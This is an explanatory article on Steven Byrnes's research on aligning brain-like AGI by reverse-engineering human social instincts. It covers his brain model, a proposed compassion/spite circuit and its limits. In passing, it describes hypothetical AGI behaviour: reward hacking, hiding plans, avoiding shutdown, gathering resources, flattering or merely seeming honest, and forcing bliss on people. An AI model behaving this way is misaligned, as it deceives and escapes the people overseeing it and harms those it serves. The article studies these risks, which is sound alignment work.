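# Steven Byrnes on giving brain-like AGI human social instincts

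## What Byrnes proposes and the picture of the brain behind it

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence want what its designers meant it to want. A flawed goal can do more harm in a more capable AI. It is a nuisance in a chess program but could be a catastrophe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could carry out whole projects without human help, such as founding a company or starting a new field of science. It would be worse in artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human.

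Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, is a research fellow at the Astera Institute. He works on alignment for brain-like AGI, a hypothetical system that learns and decides by the same principles as the human brain. His main proposal is to work out the innate drives behind human compassion and norm-following, edit them, and build something similar into the AGI. Since nobody has built such a system, the case for it depends heavily on a theory of how the brain comes to want things.

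### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem (cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum) learns from scratch during life, like an artificial neural network that starts from random numbers. The Steering Subsystem (hypothalamus and brainstem) consists of circuits that the genes specify. These include the innate drives, which produce reward or punishment, such as reward for eating when hungry and punishment when in pain. Together the drives make up the brain's reward function, the part of a learning system that scores what is happening as good or bad and so shapes what the system comes to want.

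When a hungry child walks into a bakery and eats a cinnamon bun, the Steering Subsystem issues a reward. The child's cortex had to learn the concept of a bakery from sights and smells, because no gene encodes it. After a few visits the concept itself seems good, and the child asks to go to the bakery even after lunch. A desire, in Byrnes's sense, is a learned concept like this one that has come to seem good in itself because reward followed it.

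Byrnes holds that the wish for friendship or justice begins in the same way, in small groups of cells in the hypothalamus. He gives several reasons in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (January 2026). Researchers have found cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate parenting and sociability, as well as others for aggression. If a programmer set the reward of the game-playing program MuZero permanently to zero, it would produce random outputs forever and never start pursuing justice. And a cortex that only predicts its sensory input can learn what is the case, but by Hume's law it can't derive from that what ought to be.

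The rodent findings are the most direct of these, though Byrnes only expects them to carry over to humans. Researchers also dispute the division itself. Computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly accept that the cortex learns from scratch, while evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides think genes build specialised knowledge into it. If Pinker is right, an engineer who copied only the Steering Subsystem's drives might leave out part of what makes people social.

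### The brain as reinforcement learning

Byrnes calls the brain's method actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what was rewarded. "Model-based" means the system also learns a model of the world and uses it to predict where a plan would lead. "Actor-critic" means one learned part, the actor, proposes actions or plans, and another, the critic, estimates how good they would be, generalising from past rewards to new cases. When the child thinks of going to the bakery, the actor has proposed the idea, and the critic's estimate makes it appealing. The reward from the bun then confirms or corrects that estimate.

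Byrnes chose this model partly because people invented language, science and industry without an outside teacher to supply examples. He thinks they could have done this only through trial, foresight and selection by results. He does not claim to know the exact algorithm, which he describes as a variation that nobody has invented yet.

Whoever invents brain-like AGI will be able to write any reward function into its code. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes calls this choice "by far our most important intervention point". The AGI's concepts and desires would develop without labels as it learned, and would keep changing. But programmers write the reward function themselves, and it continues to shape the AGI's desires after they no longer supervise it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* draws a similar lesson from Byrnes's work, that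 a learning machine can learn almost anything and the Steering Subsystem sets what it has to learn.

### Why such a system would be callous by default

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes observes that random actions do not build companies. An AI that achieves something impressive must have a way of finding the actions that lead there, and Byrnes knows of only two that work in practice. The AI can imitate skilled humans, or it can have consequentialist desires, which are desires about how the future turns out, and search for actions that fulfil them.

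RL and planning algorithms search for whatever scores highest, and the score doesn't include the programmer's unstated intentions. Byrnes's examples include a program described by Lehman and colleagues in 2018, which evolved to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. It learned to request moves so far away that the opposing program crashed, and won by default. Byrnes expects the same process to turn "it's good if the human is happy" into a reason to drug the human by force, and "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Gathering resources and avoiding being switched off also help with almost any goal. A system with enough foresight would hide such plans until nobody could interfere.

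"Callous" here means only that the AGI doesn't intrinsically care whether people live or die. It may have many aims. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026), Byrnes says that an AGI that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips.

On Byrnes's model, humans also run on reinforcement learning, yet most of them are decent. He attributes this to an unusual reward function that evolution gave them. Programmers usually reward outward results, such as a pressed button or a won game. The human reward function also responds to what a person is thinking. Byrnes's two main candidates for what makes people decent, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, depend on beliefs about what other people feel.

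Programs that exploit loopholes are extremely common in RL research, but mostly in games and simulations, where the programmer could patch each exploit. The claim that a far more capable system would do the same in the real world, and hide it, is an inference from how the algorithms work. No one has proved that every reward function leads to callousness. Byrnes says that no known reward function avoids it, but he thinks a solution probably exists.

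### Language models

Large language models are the other apparent counterexample, and Byrnes attributes their good behaviour to imitation. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text, mostly written by humans. The models' predictions then serve as their output, so they pick up human habits along with human knowledge. Developers later add RL, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming. Byrnes expects more RL to dilute the niceness that the models picked up from human text.

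In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), Byrnes estimates that even if RL took half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. A made-up case shows the reasoning. Suppose imitation raises the chance of solving a task from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.1%, and RL raises it from there to 90%. If each doubling of that chance counts as one bit, imitation contributed about 322 bits and RL about 10.

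Liu and colleagues (2025) reported tasks that RL-trained models solved and the original models never did in any number of attempts. Byrnes is unconvinced, because a model could improve this much without learning any new step. If a problem takes 20 correct steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time, it succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 36% of attempts. A commenter raised an objection that is harder to answer: goals and dispositions may take up very few bits and still determine whether a model is safe. Byrnes called the commenter's general view of language-model alignment very reasonable, and counting bits doesn't settle whether a model is safe.

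Byrnes expects AGI to come from a different kind of system than language models. In January 2026, his test was whether an AI could found a company and grow it over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human intervention, which the models of that time could not do. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Liron Shapira pressed him on how capable programming agents had become. Byrnes withdrew his earlier word "plateau", since language models keep improving in many respects, and granted that their power would have surprised him, but he kept his main claim. In *My AGI safety research* (December 2026), he still described the brain's learning algorithm as different from language models and more powerful.

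Others think AGI is already here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition, but it also reports strong results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent must explore unfamiliar environments and infer the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Those scores count against any claim that language models are helpless outside their training data. They are less relevant to Byrnes's narrower claim, which is about new knowledge that accumulates over months and years.

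*My research agenda and work*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, takes a middle position. It argues that developers will probably add continual learning and better self-management to language models, and that these hybrids are the most likely route to an AI that could take control. Byrnes already has a reply to this view. Either language models keep drawing their power from imitation and never reach ASI, or someone finds a way to take them far past human data, which he thinks only consequentialist search can do, and then the callousness returns. One reader objected that a good enough imitator might copy human restraint along with human inventiveness. Byrnes answered that over centuries of independent discovery something must select which new ideas to keep, and that selecting them by results would gradually erase what the model had imitated. Nobody has tested this. The question matters for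 his proposal because engineers could use a list of human-like drives directly only in a system whose desires grow out of a reward function.

### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

Byrnes sees two ways to give a brain-like AGI good motives. With controlled AGI, designers would install a specific goal they had chosen, such as "do whatever I ask you to do" or "design a better solar cell without causing catastrophic side-effects". With social-instinct AGI, they would leave the particular goals open. They would reverse-engineer the human social instincts, the innate drives and reactions from which compassion, spite, pride and norm-following develop, and give the AGI an edited set. Their trust in the AGI would depend on understanding how its goals formed.

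The editing would remove or weaken whatever causes schadenfreude, rage and the lust for power. Byrnes believes the circuits for compassion and schadenfreude are separable, so programmers could strengthen the first and turn off the second. He expects side effects and acknowledges that other good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate.

Byrnes at first recommended work on both paths, partly because they can support each other. Methods for controlling goals would help in debugging a social-instinct AGI, and social instincts could make a controlled AGI less likely to behave in wildly unexpected ways. It was also unclear which path was feasible. Kind humans show that drives can lead to kindness, but there is no natural example of a controlled AGI. And nobody knew which result people would prefer once the details were clear.

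His preference has since become clearer. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes wrote that both plans had "severe issues" and had begun to look like two points on one spectrum. With controlled AGI, he doubted that an installed goal would survive as the AGI kept learning, and he disliked how alien its motives would be. With social instincts, he worried that they work as hoped only in an agent that runs at human speed, in a human society, with some balance of power. By July 2026 he was "much more pessimistic" about controlled AGI than about the alternative. This is a relative judgement, as he put his probability of doom at 90% when Shapira asked.

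Byrnes's argument for this preference is that if humans can do things that lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too. If humans cannot, he argues, the outlook is hopeless whatever anyone builds.

The argument gives a reason to think that a solution exists, but most of the work of finding it lies in determining what "sufficiently" requires. An AGI will probably fall outside the human range in some respects, and the argument does not establish which similarities matter: drives, body, culture, pace of life, or living among equals. It also leaves open which humans to copy. Byrnes notes that some people are helping with the dangers of AI while others make them worse, and he now wants a theory of how differences in innate drives produce different adult characters.

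### Why a loving family is not enough

Byrnes sums up the social-instinct path in a formula that he calls somewhat oversimplified:

(appropriate innate social instincts) + (appropriate life experience) = (AGI with prosocial goals and values)

Experience supplies concepts, such as who one's friends are and what hurts them, and the instincts supply the reward that makes those concepts matter. Byrnes argues that without the instincts, it would not be enough to raise an AGI in a loving human family, as people new to the subject often suggest. He points to stories of people who gave wolves and chimpanzees affection and firm boundaries from birth, in which somebody often lost a limb.

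Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, explained the mistake in the blog post "Detached Lever Fallacy" (2008). Children respond to kindness with kindness because natural selection built that response into humans. Kind parenting is like a lever that works because it is connected to machinery already in the child. Good parenting has nothing to act on in an AI without that machinery, so a paperclip maximiser raised by devoted parents would still be a paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky adds that a programmer who could make an AI become kind if treated kindly could more easily make it kind however it was treated.

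In 2017, Jilk and colleagues proposed a more careful version of the idea, which is to install human-like social instincts first and then raise the AGI in a family. Byrnes thinks this would probably work as far as life experience goes, though how long a childhood's influence lasts is a further question. His main doubt is a practical one about speed.

Silicon chips operate about 10 million times faster than neurons, taking roughly half a nanosecond per step compared with five milliseconds. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running operations in parallel, the AGI would still think 1,000 times faster than a person. It could live through 20 years of experience in about 7.3 days.

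The AGI's human family cannot speed up. If the upbringing required 5,000 hours of live conversation, that would take 208 days around the clock, about 28 times as long as everything else. Ten copies of the AGI could talk to ten people at once and pool what they learned, which would cut the time to 21 days, nearly three times as long as the rest. Developers may also need many training runs before one succeeds. A team that insisted on live contact would fall behind rivals who had persuaded themselves, rightly or wrongly, that they could skip it.

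Byrnes therefore looks for ways to reduce live contact with people. He suspects that children learn more of their social behaviour by watching others than by direct instruction, and cites anthropological evidence that explicit teaching is rare in most cultures. If so, an AGI might learn largely from videos, which it could play at high speed. Programmers could mark which characters deserve admiration. He presents the idea as speculation and says the AGI would need the social instincts first.

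## How compassion and the wish for approval might arise, and how to build them into an AGI

An AGI could learn kindness from videos of people only if something in it already reacted to how those people felt. Human brains have such reactions, but it is hard to explain how genes could produce them.

### The symbol grounding problem

The cortex learns its concepts from scratch, so they come without labels. Byrnes compares its contents to a vast table of entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Pattern 387294 might stand for "my friend is sad" in one person's brain, while another person's brain uses a different pattern for it. The symbol grounding problem is how the Steering Subsystem can respond to the right pattern with sympathy, and not with hunger or fear, when the genes cannot specify in advance which pattern it will be.

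The layout of the cortex helps only a little. Genes direct sounds to one area and sights to another, so a pattern's location gives some hint of what it is about. But a man may be thrilled if Jun tells him that Xiu thinks he's cute and embarrassed if Jun names Fang instead, even though both messages reach his brain as the same kind of data.

Byrnes taught himself neuroscience largely to solve this problem, which had puzzled him since 2019. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he proposed an answer built from four mechanisms that he calls ingredients.

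### Four ingredients

Byrnes's account starts with innate detectors in the brainstem, which respond to simple patterns in sensory data, such as the skittering motion of a spider. These detectors are much cruder than learned concepts, so a centipede can set off the spider detector, while a venomous spider that sits still may not. Byrnes is confident that nearly all animals also have detectors for conspecifics, or members of their own species, because they behave in distinct ways toward their own kind, such as when mating, fighting and caring for them. In humans, these detectors would respond to faces, voices, touch and a human gait. Byrnes proposes that they all switch on a single signal in the Steering Subsystem, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag.

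A detector responds only to what is present, but people also get nervous when told there is a spider behind them. Byrnes explains this with short-term predictors, small learning circuits that he places mainly in the amygdala and parts of the striatum. A predictor receives what the cortex is currently representing and learns to predict a particular innate reaction. Each time the spider detector causes alarm, the predictor adjusts so that similar thoughts produce the same output in future. That output can set off the alarm by itself, so the word "spider" may be enough. The thought of an absent friend can switch on the conspecific flag in the same way.

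In *Social drives 1* (November 2025), Byrnes uses the spider to explain why the reward function, too, must respond to a mere thought. Suppose the brain punished a person only while a spider was visible. Closing their eyes would stop the punishment. They might stay uneasy for a while, because an unseen spider resembles a seen one. But since no punishment would ever follow the unseen spider, the learning algorithm would eventually pick up the difference, and the person would learn that closing their eyes solves the problem. A predictor that feeds into the reward function prevents this, because the belief that a spider is nearby then brings real punishment. Sympathy for a distant friend needs the same arrangement if it is to last.

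Predictors could easily learn the wrong thing. Someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears should not learn to fear Taylor Swift. Byrnes's third ingredient, involuntary attention, addresses this problem. When the spider detector fires, the brainstem turns the eyes towards the spider and forces the cortex to represent what they see, which pushes out the daydream. The brainstem also controls when the predictor learns. A predictor for visible dangers would still produce outputs during a daydream, but it would update only while the person was attending to vision.

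In the comments under *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes reposted an exchange with a critic who thought this filter was too coarse. The critic argued that when a spider lands on an old exercise bike in a basement, the person is looking at the bike too, yet nobody becomes afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepted that the brain learns something about the bike. He argued that a single scare attaches a little alarm to the bike, the basement and the lighting, usually too little to notice in other settings, and that harmless encounters with other bikes cancel it. This fits what psychologists know about how fears fade, but an effect too small to notice is hard to check against everyday experience.

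The fourth ingredient is a brief readout of another person's feelings. The cortex has learned concepts for one's own feelings, such as pleasure and stress, and these normally have to match signals from the body. Byrnes proposes that the conspecific flag lifts this constraint for a fraction of a second. Other thoughts, which at that moment are about the person who set off the detector, can then activate the feeling concepts. A feeling concept that becomes active therefore most likely represents how that person seems to feel.

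Suppose a girl has learned from her own life that pleasure goes with smiling. While she attends to her own feelings, a predictor learns to link her concept of pleasure with the Steering Subsystem's innate pleasure signal. Later, seeing somebody else smile activates her concept of smiling, which weakly activates her concept of pleasure, which weakly activates the predictor. The predictor's output gives the Steering Subsystem a signal it can use. The predictor does not learn at such moments, so it keeps the connection even though the pleasure was not hers.

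The brain must also distinguish another person's feelings from its own reaction to that person. Byrnes gives the example of an employee with a tyrannical boss, Zoe. One predictor uses vision and learns to associate the sight of Zoe with the employee's own stress. Another uses the feeling concepts and responds when Zoe herself seems stressed. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can react directly to what others seem to feel, but not to what they see or think. For example, if the employee imagines that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, no innate circuit can respond to that, because genes don't encode the concept of a saxophone.

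One reader suggested a simpler mechanism, an innate ability to read facial expressions. Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. The reader then mentioned tone of voice, which blind people can hear, so an innate ability to read emotional cues remains a possible alternative.

### One circuit, four kinds of reward

Byrnes combines these ingredients into what he calls the compassion/spite circuit. Whenever the conspecific flag is on, the circuit produces a reward that is roughly

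(friend or enemy) × (how much seems to be at stake) × (how pleased the other person seems)

The first factor is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The second is physiological arousal, which can jump within a fraction of a second of noticing somebody important. The third comes from the readout of feelings and is negative if the other person seems unhappy.

Suppose Nina has cooked dinner. Her friend Ahmed takes a bite, turns to her, makes eye contact and smiles. Her brainstem detects the eye contact, switches on the flag, raises her arousal and directs her attention to Ahmed. For an instant, her concepts of feelings stop tracking her own body. Ahmed's smile activates her concept of pleasure, and the predictor sends a pleasure signal to the Steering Subsystem. Because the flag is on, the signal counts as Ahmed's pleasure. Ahmed is a friend, so Nina gets a reward, and her high arousal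 makes it large.

What Nina comes to want depends on what the rewarded moments have in common. The circuit fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact with her, turns to face her or says "hey", and at those moments the person is almost always thinking about her. After many such moments, she wants Ahmed to be pleased with her. The circuit also fires when his mind is on something else, such as when she hears him laughing in the next room or learns that he is ill, so she comes to want him to be happy whether or not he is thinking of her. Byrnes had previously treated the wish to be liked as a separate drive, and he was surprised to find that a circuit for compassion would also produce it.

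In Byrnes's account, one circuit produces both desires, but some people crave approval and show little compassion because different events set off the circuit in different people. Someone who hardly reacts to a distant voice but reacts strongly to eye contact would receive most of her rewards while others were thinking about her, and would end up caring more about approval. He suggests that many autistic people have the opposite pattern, because they notice people at a distance but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. He also predicts that thrill-seekers and others with low arousal will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, though he has not checked this.

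Arousal also affects whose approval matters. Byrnes now thinks that how much people want someone's approval depends on how much seems to be at stake with that person, which would explain why they react strongly to the approval of a boss they only mildly like. He used to think it was proportional to how much they admired the person. How the brain sorts people into friends and enemies is less clear. Byrnes suggests that people gradually come to see someone as a friend if that person brings them good things, such as food when they are hungry, but he expects many other innate circuits to contribute.

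In *Social drives 1*, he sorts the circuit's rewards into four streams:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: wanting friends to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting friends to like, admire and give credit to oneself |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights with enemies |

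"Compassion" and "the wish for approval" are names for groups of situations, and one circuit can produce both rewards, one after the other. Byrnes suspects that different cells handle friends and enemies.

A reader of *Social drives 1* listed feelings that do not seem to fit the table, including envy of a friend who wins an award and compassion for an injured enemy soldier. Byrnes replied that envy is a form of frustrated craving, not a social instinct, and compared it to what a child who loves juice feels while watching another child drink it. He explained compassion for the soldier by suggesting that people can switch between seeing someone as an enemy and as a friend within a second or two, depending on what they notice about that person. Both answers are plausible, but if people can switch that quickly, the second could fit almost any mixture of feelings unless someone can independently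 measure which way a person is seeing the other.

The reader proposed measuring it through the face, by recording muscle activity in the brow and cheek while a volunteer thought about a rival's good and bad sides in turn. Byrnes doubted this would settle anything, because nobody knows how facial expressions map onto his proposed signals and he could easily explain either result. He said he rarely has two plausible hypotheses for an experiment to decide between, since it is hard to find even one that fits everything known about the brain.

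### How well supported the circuit is

Byrnes is less confident in the later parts of his argument. He calls the two subsystems, the innate detectors, and the short-term predictors "rock-solid" in his mind, though evolutionary psychologists would dispute the two subsystems. He feels "pretty good" about involuntary attention and the readout of feelings. The compassion/spite circuit is much more speculative, and he describes it as oversimplified at best. In the abstract of a PDF version from May 2026, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he still presents his answer as a sketch.

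Nobody has found the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. Byrnes's best guess is one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. He suggests that researchers look for it by first locating one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, then tracing its outputs and studying each target in turn. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which he thinks is feasible within years, would also help.

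Experiments show that rats sometimes help each other in flexible ways. Byrnes cites Márquez and colleagues (2015), whose rats helped other rats by choosing one arm of a T-shaped maze, and Bartal and colleagues (2014), whose rats freed trapped rats only when they felt friendly towards them. He concedes that both results could occur without the circuit he proposes. For instance, happy rats might squeak in a particular way, and other rats might find the squeak rewarding. He found no evidence on whether rats make an effort to harm rats they hate.

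In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence about social drives in the hypothalamus. They housed adult female mice alone for up to five days, then reunited them with their sisters for ten minutes and measured how long the mice interacted. In all six strains tested, isolated mice sought more contact than group-housed mice. In the most sensitive strain, an hour together was enough to satisfy the need for contact that had built up over five days alone.

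The researchers recorded cells in the medial preoptic nucleus, close to where Byrnes expects to find his flag. One group of cells was active during isolation and fell silent when a companion returned, and a separate group did the reverse. The researchers then used light to control the cells:

- When they activated the isolation cells in ten mice that lived in groups, the mice sought more contact. In another test, eight mice avoided the chamber in which this stimulation occurred.
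- When they inhibited the isolation cells in eight mice before a reunion, the mice sought less contact than usual.
- When they activated the reunion cells in six isolated mice, the mice also sought less contact. Seven mice in a separate test preferred the chamber with this stimulation.
- When they inhibited the reunion cells in eight mice, contact did not increase, possibly because the method had reached only some of the cells.

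These results support the idea that small, genetically identifiable groups of hypothalamic cells can make company pleasant and isolation unpleasant. The reunion cells also inhibit the isolation cells directly. In The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, Catherine Dulac, who led the study, compares this to the opposed groups of cells that control hunger. Byrnes expects "friend" and "enemy" to work similarly, as two groups of cells that inhibit each other.

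But the study did not test whether one mouse responds to another's feelings, and its results on touch suggest that the drive for company, unlike compassion, doesn't require such a response. Mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider for three days later sought about as much contact as mice that had been entirely alone. But running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth reduced isolated mice's need for company. The cloth inhibited more than 90% of the 15 isolation cells that Liu and colleagues recorded and excited about 35% of the 27 reunion cells. The reunion cells also responded more to familiar siblings than to an unfamiliar female or a pup, so they probably don't signal the presence of mice in general. Byrnes cites the study as evidence about loneliness, which he thinks has a separate circuit.

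### Which drives to keep

An engineer could build the compassion/spite circuit into an AGI even if human brains turned out to work differently. But Byrnes expects the circuit to produce decent behaviour in an AGI because he thinks it does so in people. If he is wrong about people, that expectation would lose much of its support.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes proposes to keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the other two. The change looks simple, since programmers could make the friend-or-enemy setting always positive. He thinks sympathy for victims and ordinary planning would be enough for an AGI without spite to stand up to bullies. He also doesn't think the drives behind play, lust, loneliness or the wish to be feared would be useful for alignment. In his view, the engineering principles behind love, which some people say an AGI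 must feel for humanity, are much the same as those behind sympathy and approval.

Byrnes is more concerned that an AGI that never felt spite might fail to recognise it in a human. On his account, people recognise an emotion in others using predictors that learned from their own experience of it. He thinks designers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, unless they can find another way for the AGI to recognise emotions.

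### What an AGI would need

Byrnes lists three requirements for building these drives into an AGI. The AGI must have concepts of human emotions, with labels that the reward function can use. It must apply those concepts when it notices or thinks about people. The resulting thoughts must trigger something like Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

Byrnes sees three ways to give an AGI concepts of emotions. Designers could copy the brain by giving the AGI human-like emotions of its own and a system that learns to label them. They could instead let the AGI watch many hours of video, from which it would form the concepts in order to predict what people do. The designers would then search its network for those concepts and label them by hand. Or they could write the concepts into the code. Byrnes thinks this last option makes little sense, because listing the emotions is the easy part, and the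 AGI would still have to learn how sadness, for example, relates to faces, voices and situations.

Byrnes leans towards finding the concepts and labelling them, but the AGI will keep learning, and a label that was correct at first may stop meaning what the programmers intended. All three options would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions, which does not exist. A complete wiring diagram of a human brain might make one possible, but only after a great deal of work to interpret it.

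For the second requirement, the only plausible method Byrnes can think of is to follow the brain's steps. Programmers would use ordinary machine learning to detect human faces and speech, direct the AGI's attention to the people detected, and make paying attention to people somewhat rewarding in itself. Byrnes would tune the detectors to people, not animals. Animals would then do well to the extent that people wanted them to, and he expects that people generally would want this when it required no sacrifice from them.

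Videos could help with the third requirement, but only for Sympathy Reward, because a person in a recording can be happy or sad but cannot be thinking about the AGI that is watching. Approval Reward needs live people who respond to what the AGI does, for example by saying "great!" when it solves a problem. This brings back the slow and expensive human contact that Byrnes had hoped to reduce. However, programmers would have more control than parents of teenagers do, since they could choose whose approval the AGI cared about by having it recognise particular people.

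### How approval becomes pride

Approval Reward alone does not determine what an AGI would be proud of, so it could learn either to be honest or to seem honest. Byrnes describes two ways a person can come to take pride in something, which he regards as the ends of a spectrum. He illustrates both with Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

On the person-first route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine. When he talks about wine, his friends are pleased with him, and he gets Approval Reward. He then enjoys imagining their reaction, even when he is alone, and being a connoisseur becomes part of how he sees himself.

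On the desire-first route, Bob starts out loving wine. When he meets someone who talks about it enthusiastically, he finds the conversation exciting and begins to admire that person. Approval Reward then makes him want such people to admire him, so he takes pride in his own knowledge of wine. Byrnes thinks a second mechanism may lead to the same result, in which Bob's delight in wine carries over into his sense of how others feel about it. He once explained this as a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes, but now leans towards a kind of cross-talk between thoughts. If that is right, the effect is more likely to last in a highly intelligent AGI, which would soon correct a mistaken belief. He considers the question important and is still unsure of the details.

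Byrnes prefers the desire-first route for an AGI. On the person-first route, designers could choose whose approval mattered, say a man called Hugh, but they would have little control over how the AGI won it. Hugh's show of approval would be common to all the occasions when he approved, while honesty might not be. The AGI would also find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest, since the impression it made would help it predict what Hugh did next. Designers could try to stop this learning early, before the AGI discovered flattery and deceit, but Byrnes doubts that sincere honesty would come first.

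On the desire-first route, designers would make the AGI dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things. This would not make it safe by itself, because any capable agent has practical reasons to avoid confusion. Byrnes hopes that, combined with Approval Reward, these desires would grow into pride in being honest and clear with people. He would still want real people involved, because the AGI needs someone to share its insights with, and because wanting their approval can lead it to respect fairness, though it may also be tempted to flatter them.

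The main evidence for this route is Byrnes's own character. He says it explains his scruples about honesty and his urge to share whatever he has worked out, though he admits that he may like the idea partly because it is familiar. He also says that nobody who understood AI but knew nothing about humans would design such a roundabout system. This could mean that the system would break easily in unfamiliar conditions, or that a simpler principle lies behind it. Byrnes also wonders whether an AGI might allow a third route, in which programmers inspect its thoughts and intervene directly, but he has not worked out what that would look like.

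## Why an AGI with human-like drives may still be unsafe

Byrnes describes an easy argument for trusting a social-instinct AGI, which would apply if the AGI fell within the human range in every respect. Designers could then expect it to behave as people do. But the AGI almost certainly won't fall within that range, because its body, upbringing and speed of thought will differ from a person's. Its designers may also copy the drives incompletely. Byrnes suggests they might realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behaviour.

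The harder argument requires explaining exactly how innate drives and experience combine to produce human morality, so that designers can work out which differences matter. Byrnes says this explanation would fill a textbook that nobody has written. Designers could gather more evidence by inspecting the AGI's thoughts and testing it in a closed environment, but he doubts this would be enough on its own.

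Such a theory would have to cover differences in intelligence, among others. An AGI could have ten times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a human brain, and nobody knows how that would affect its motives. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in people. The mathematician Emmy Noether was brilliant and, as far as he can tell, a good person. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted eugenics, was also brilliant, and Byrnes despises him. Even if smarter people tended to be kinder, Byrnes would hesitate to assume that the pattern continued far beyond the human range.

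### Sympathy for too few or too many

Innate detectors help trigger sympathy in people. They reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria, but people differ about cases in between, such as flies. An AGI that drew the line in the wrong place might treat humans as humans treat bacteria, or spend resources that people needed on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes thinks Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, made the second kind of mistake when he tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA.

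The line can also move. Someone who sees bees as automatons may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends do. Byrnes speculates that until around 1300–800 BC, realistic images seemed alive to adults in the Near East. This would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed the statues of their gods and took the statues to visit one another.

Sympathy Reward creates a motive to care about fewer beings. Seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, and a person can end the unpleasantness either by helping or by looking away. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists five ways sympathy can fail: people may ignore the sufferer, stop seeing them as a person, see them as an enemy, see them as unimportant, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine. He finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps looking than that people look away. He explains this partly by Approval Reward, since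 people like to imagine that others would find them compassionate, and partly by anxiety, which pulls their attention back to the problem.

Byrnes's design, which has detectors tuned to humans and no setting for treating people as enemies, would close some of these escape routes. Programmers would still need a way to stop the AGI from concluding that people are unimportant or happier than they are. A reader of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* added that sympathy might fade with distance. An AGI could then care intensely about one country and hardly at all about the others.

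### Forcing happiness on people

An AGI that sympathised with the right beings could still treat them terribly. Sympathy Reward mainly produces a consequentialist desire for people to feel more pleasure and less pain. A powerful AGI with only this desire might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. It might instead kill everyone and fill the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes thinks the vast majority of people would reject this future, though he says it is not the worst possible one.

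Humans have a weaker form of the same motive. Byrnes thinks sympathy gives people some motive to put an unhappy person into an Experience Machine, an imaginary device that supplies pleasant illusions, even if the person objects. It could also motivate them to slip an antidepressant into someone's drink, and he suggests that it once helped to motivate lobotomies. Approval Reward counters this motive by leading people to take pride in respecting the wishes of others, and in humans it is usually the stronger of the two.

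Byrnes examines how Sympathy Reward would affect an AGI through a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, who represent his own conflicting views. The optimist argues that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would make the AGI force bliss on people and an extremely weak one would have no effect, so there should be a range in between where sympathy matters without overriding everything else. The pessimist replies that this is little help if nobody knows where the range is.

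A toy calculation, which is this reference's own and not Byrnes's, shows why the range might be hard to find. Suppose the AGI gives each plan a score:

score = w × sympathy + approval

Here w is the strength of Sympathy Reward. Respecting people's wishes scores 10 for sympathy and 5 for approval, while forced bliss scores 100 and −50. Forced bliss wins if 100w − 50 > 10w + 5, which means w is above about 0.61. A designer who set w to 0.3 would seem to have left a wide margin.

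Now suppose the AGI becomes more powerful and can produce far more intense bliss, which raises the forced-bliss plan's sympathy score to 1,000. If its approval score stays at −50, the plan wins whenever w is above about 0.06.

| Plan | Sympathy | Approval | Score at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect people's wishes | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Force bliss on people | 100 | −50 | −20 |
| Force more intense bliss on people | 1,000 | −50 | 250 |
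| The same, with ten times the disapproval | 1,000 | −500 | −200 |

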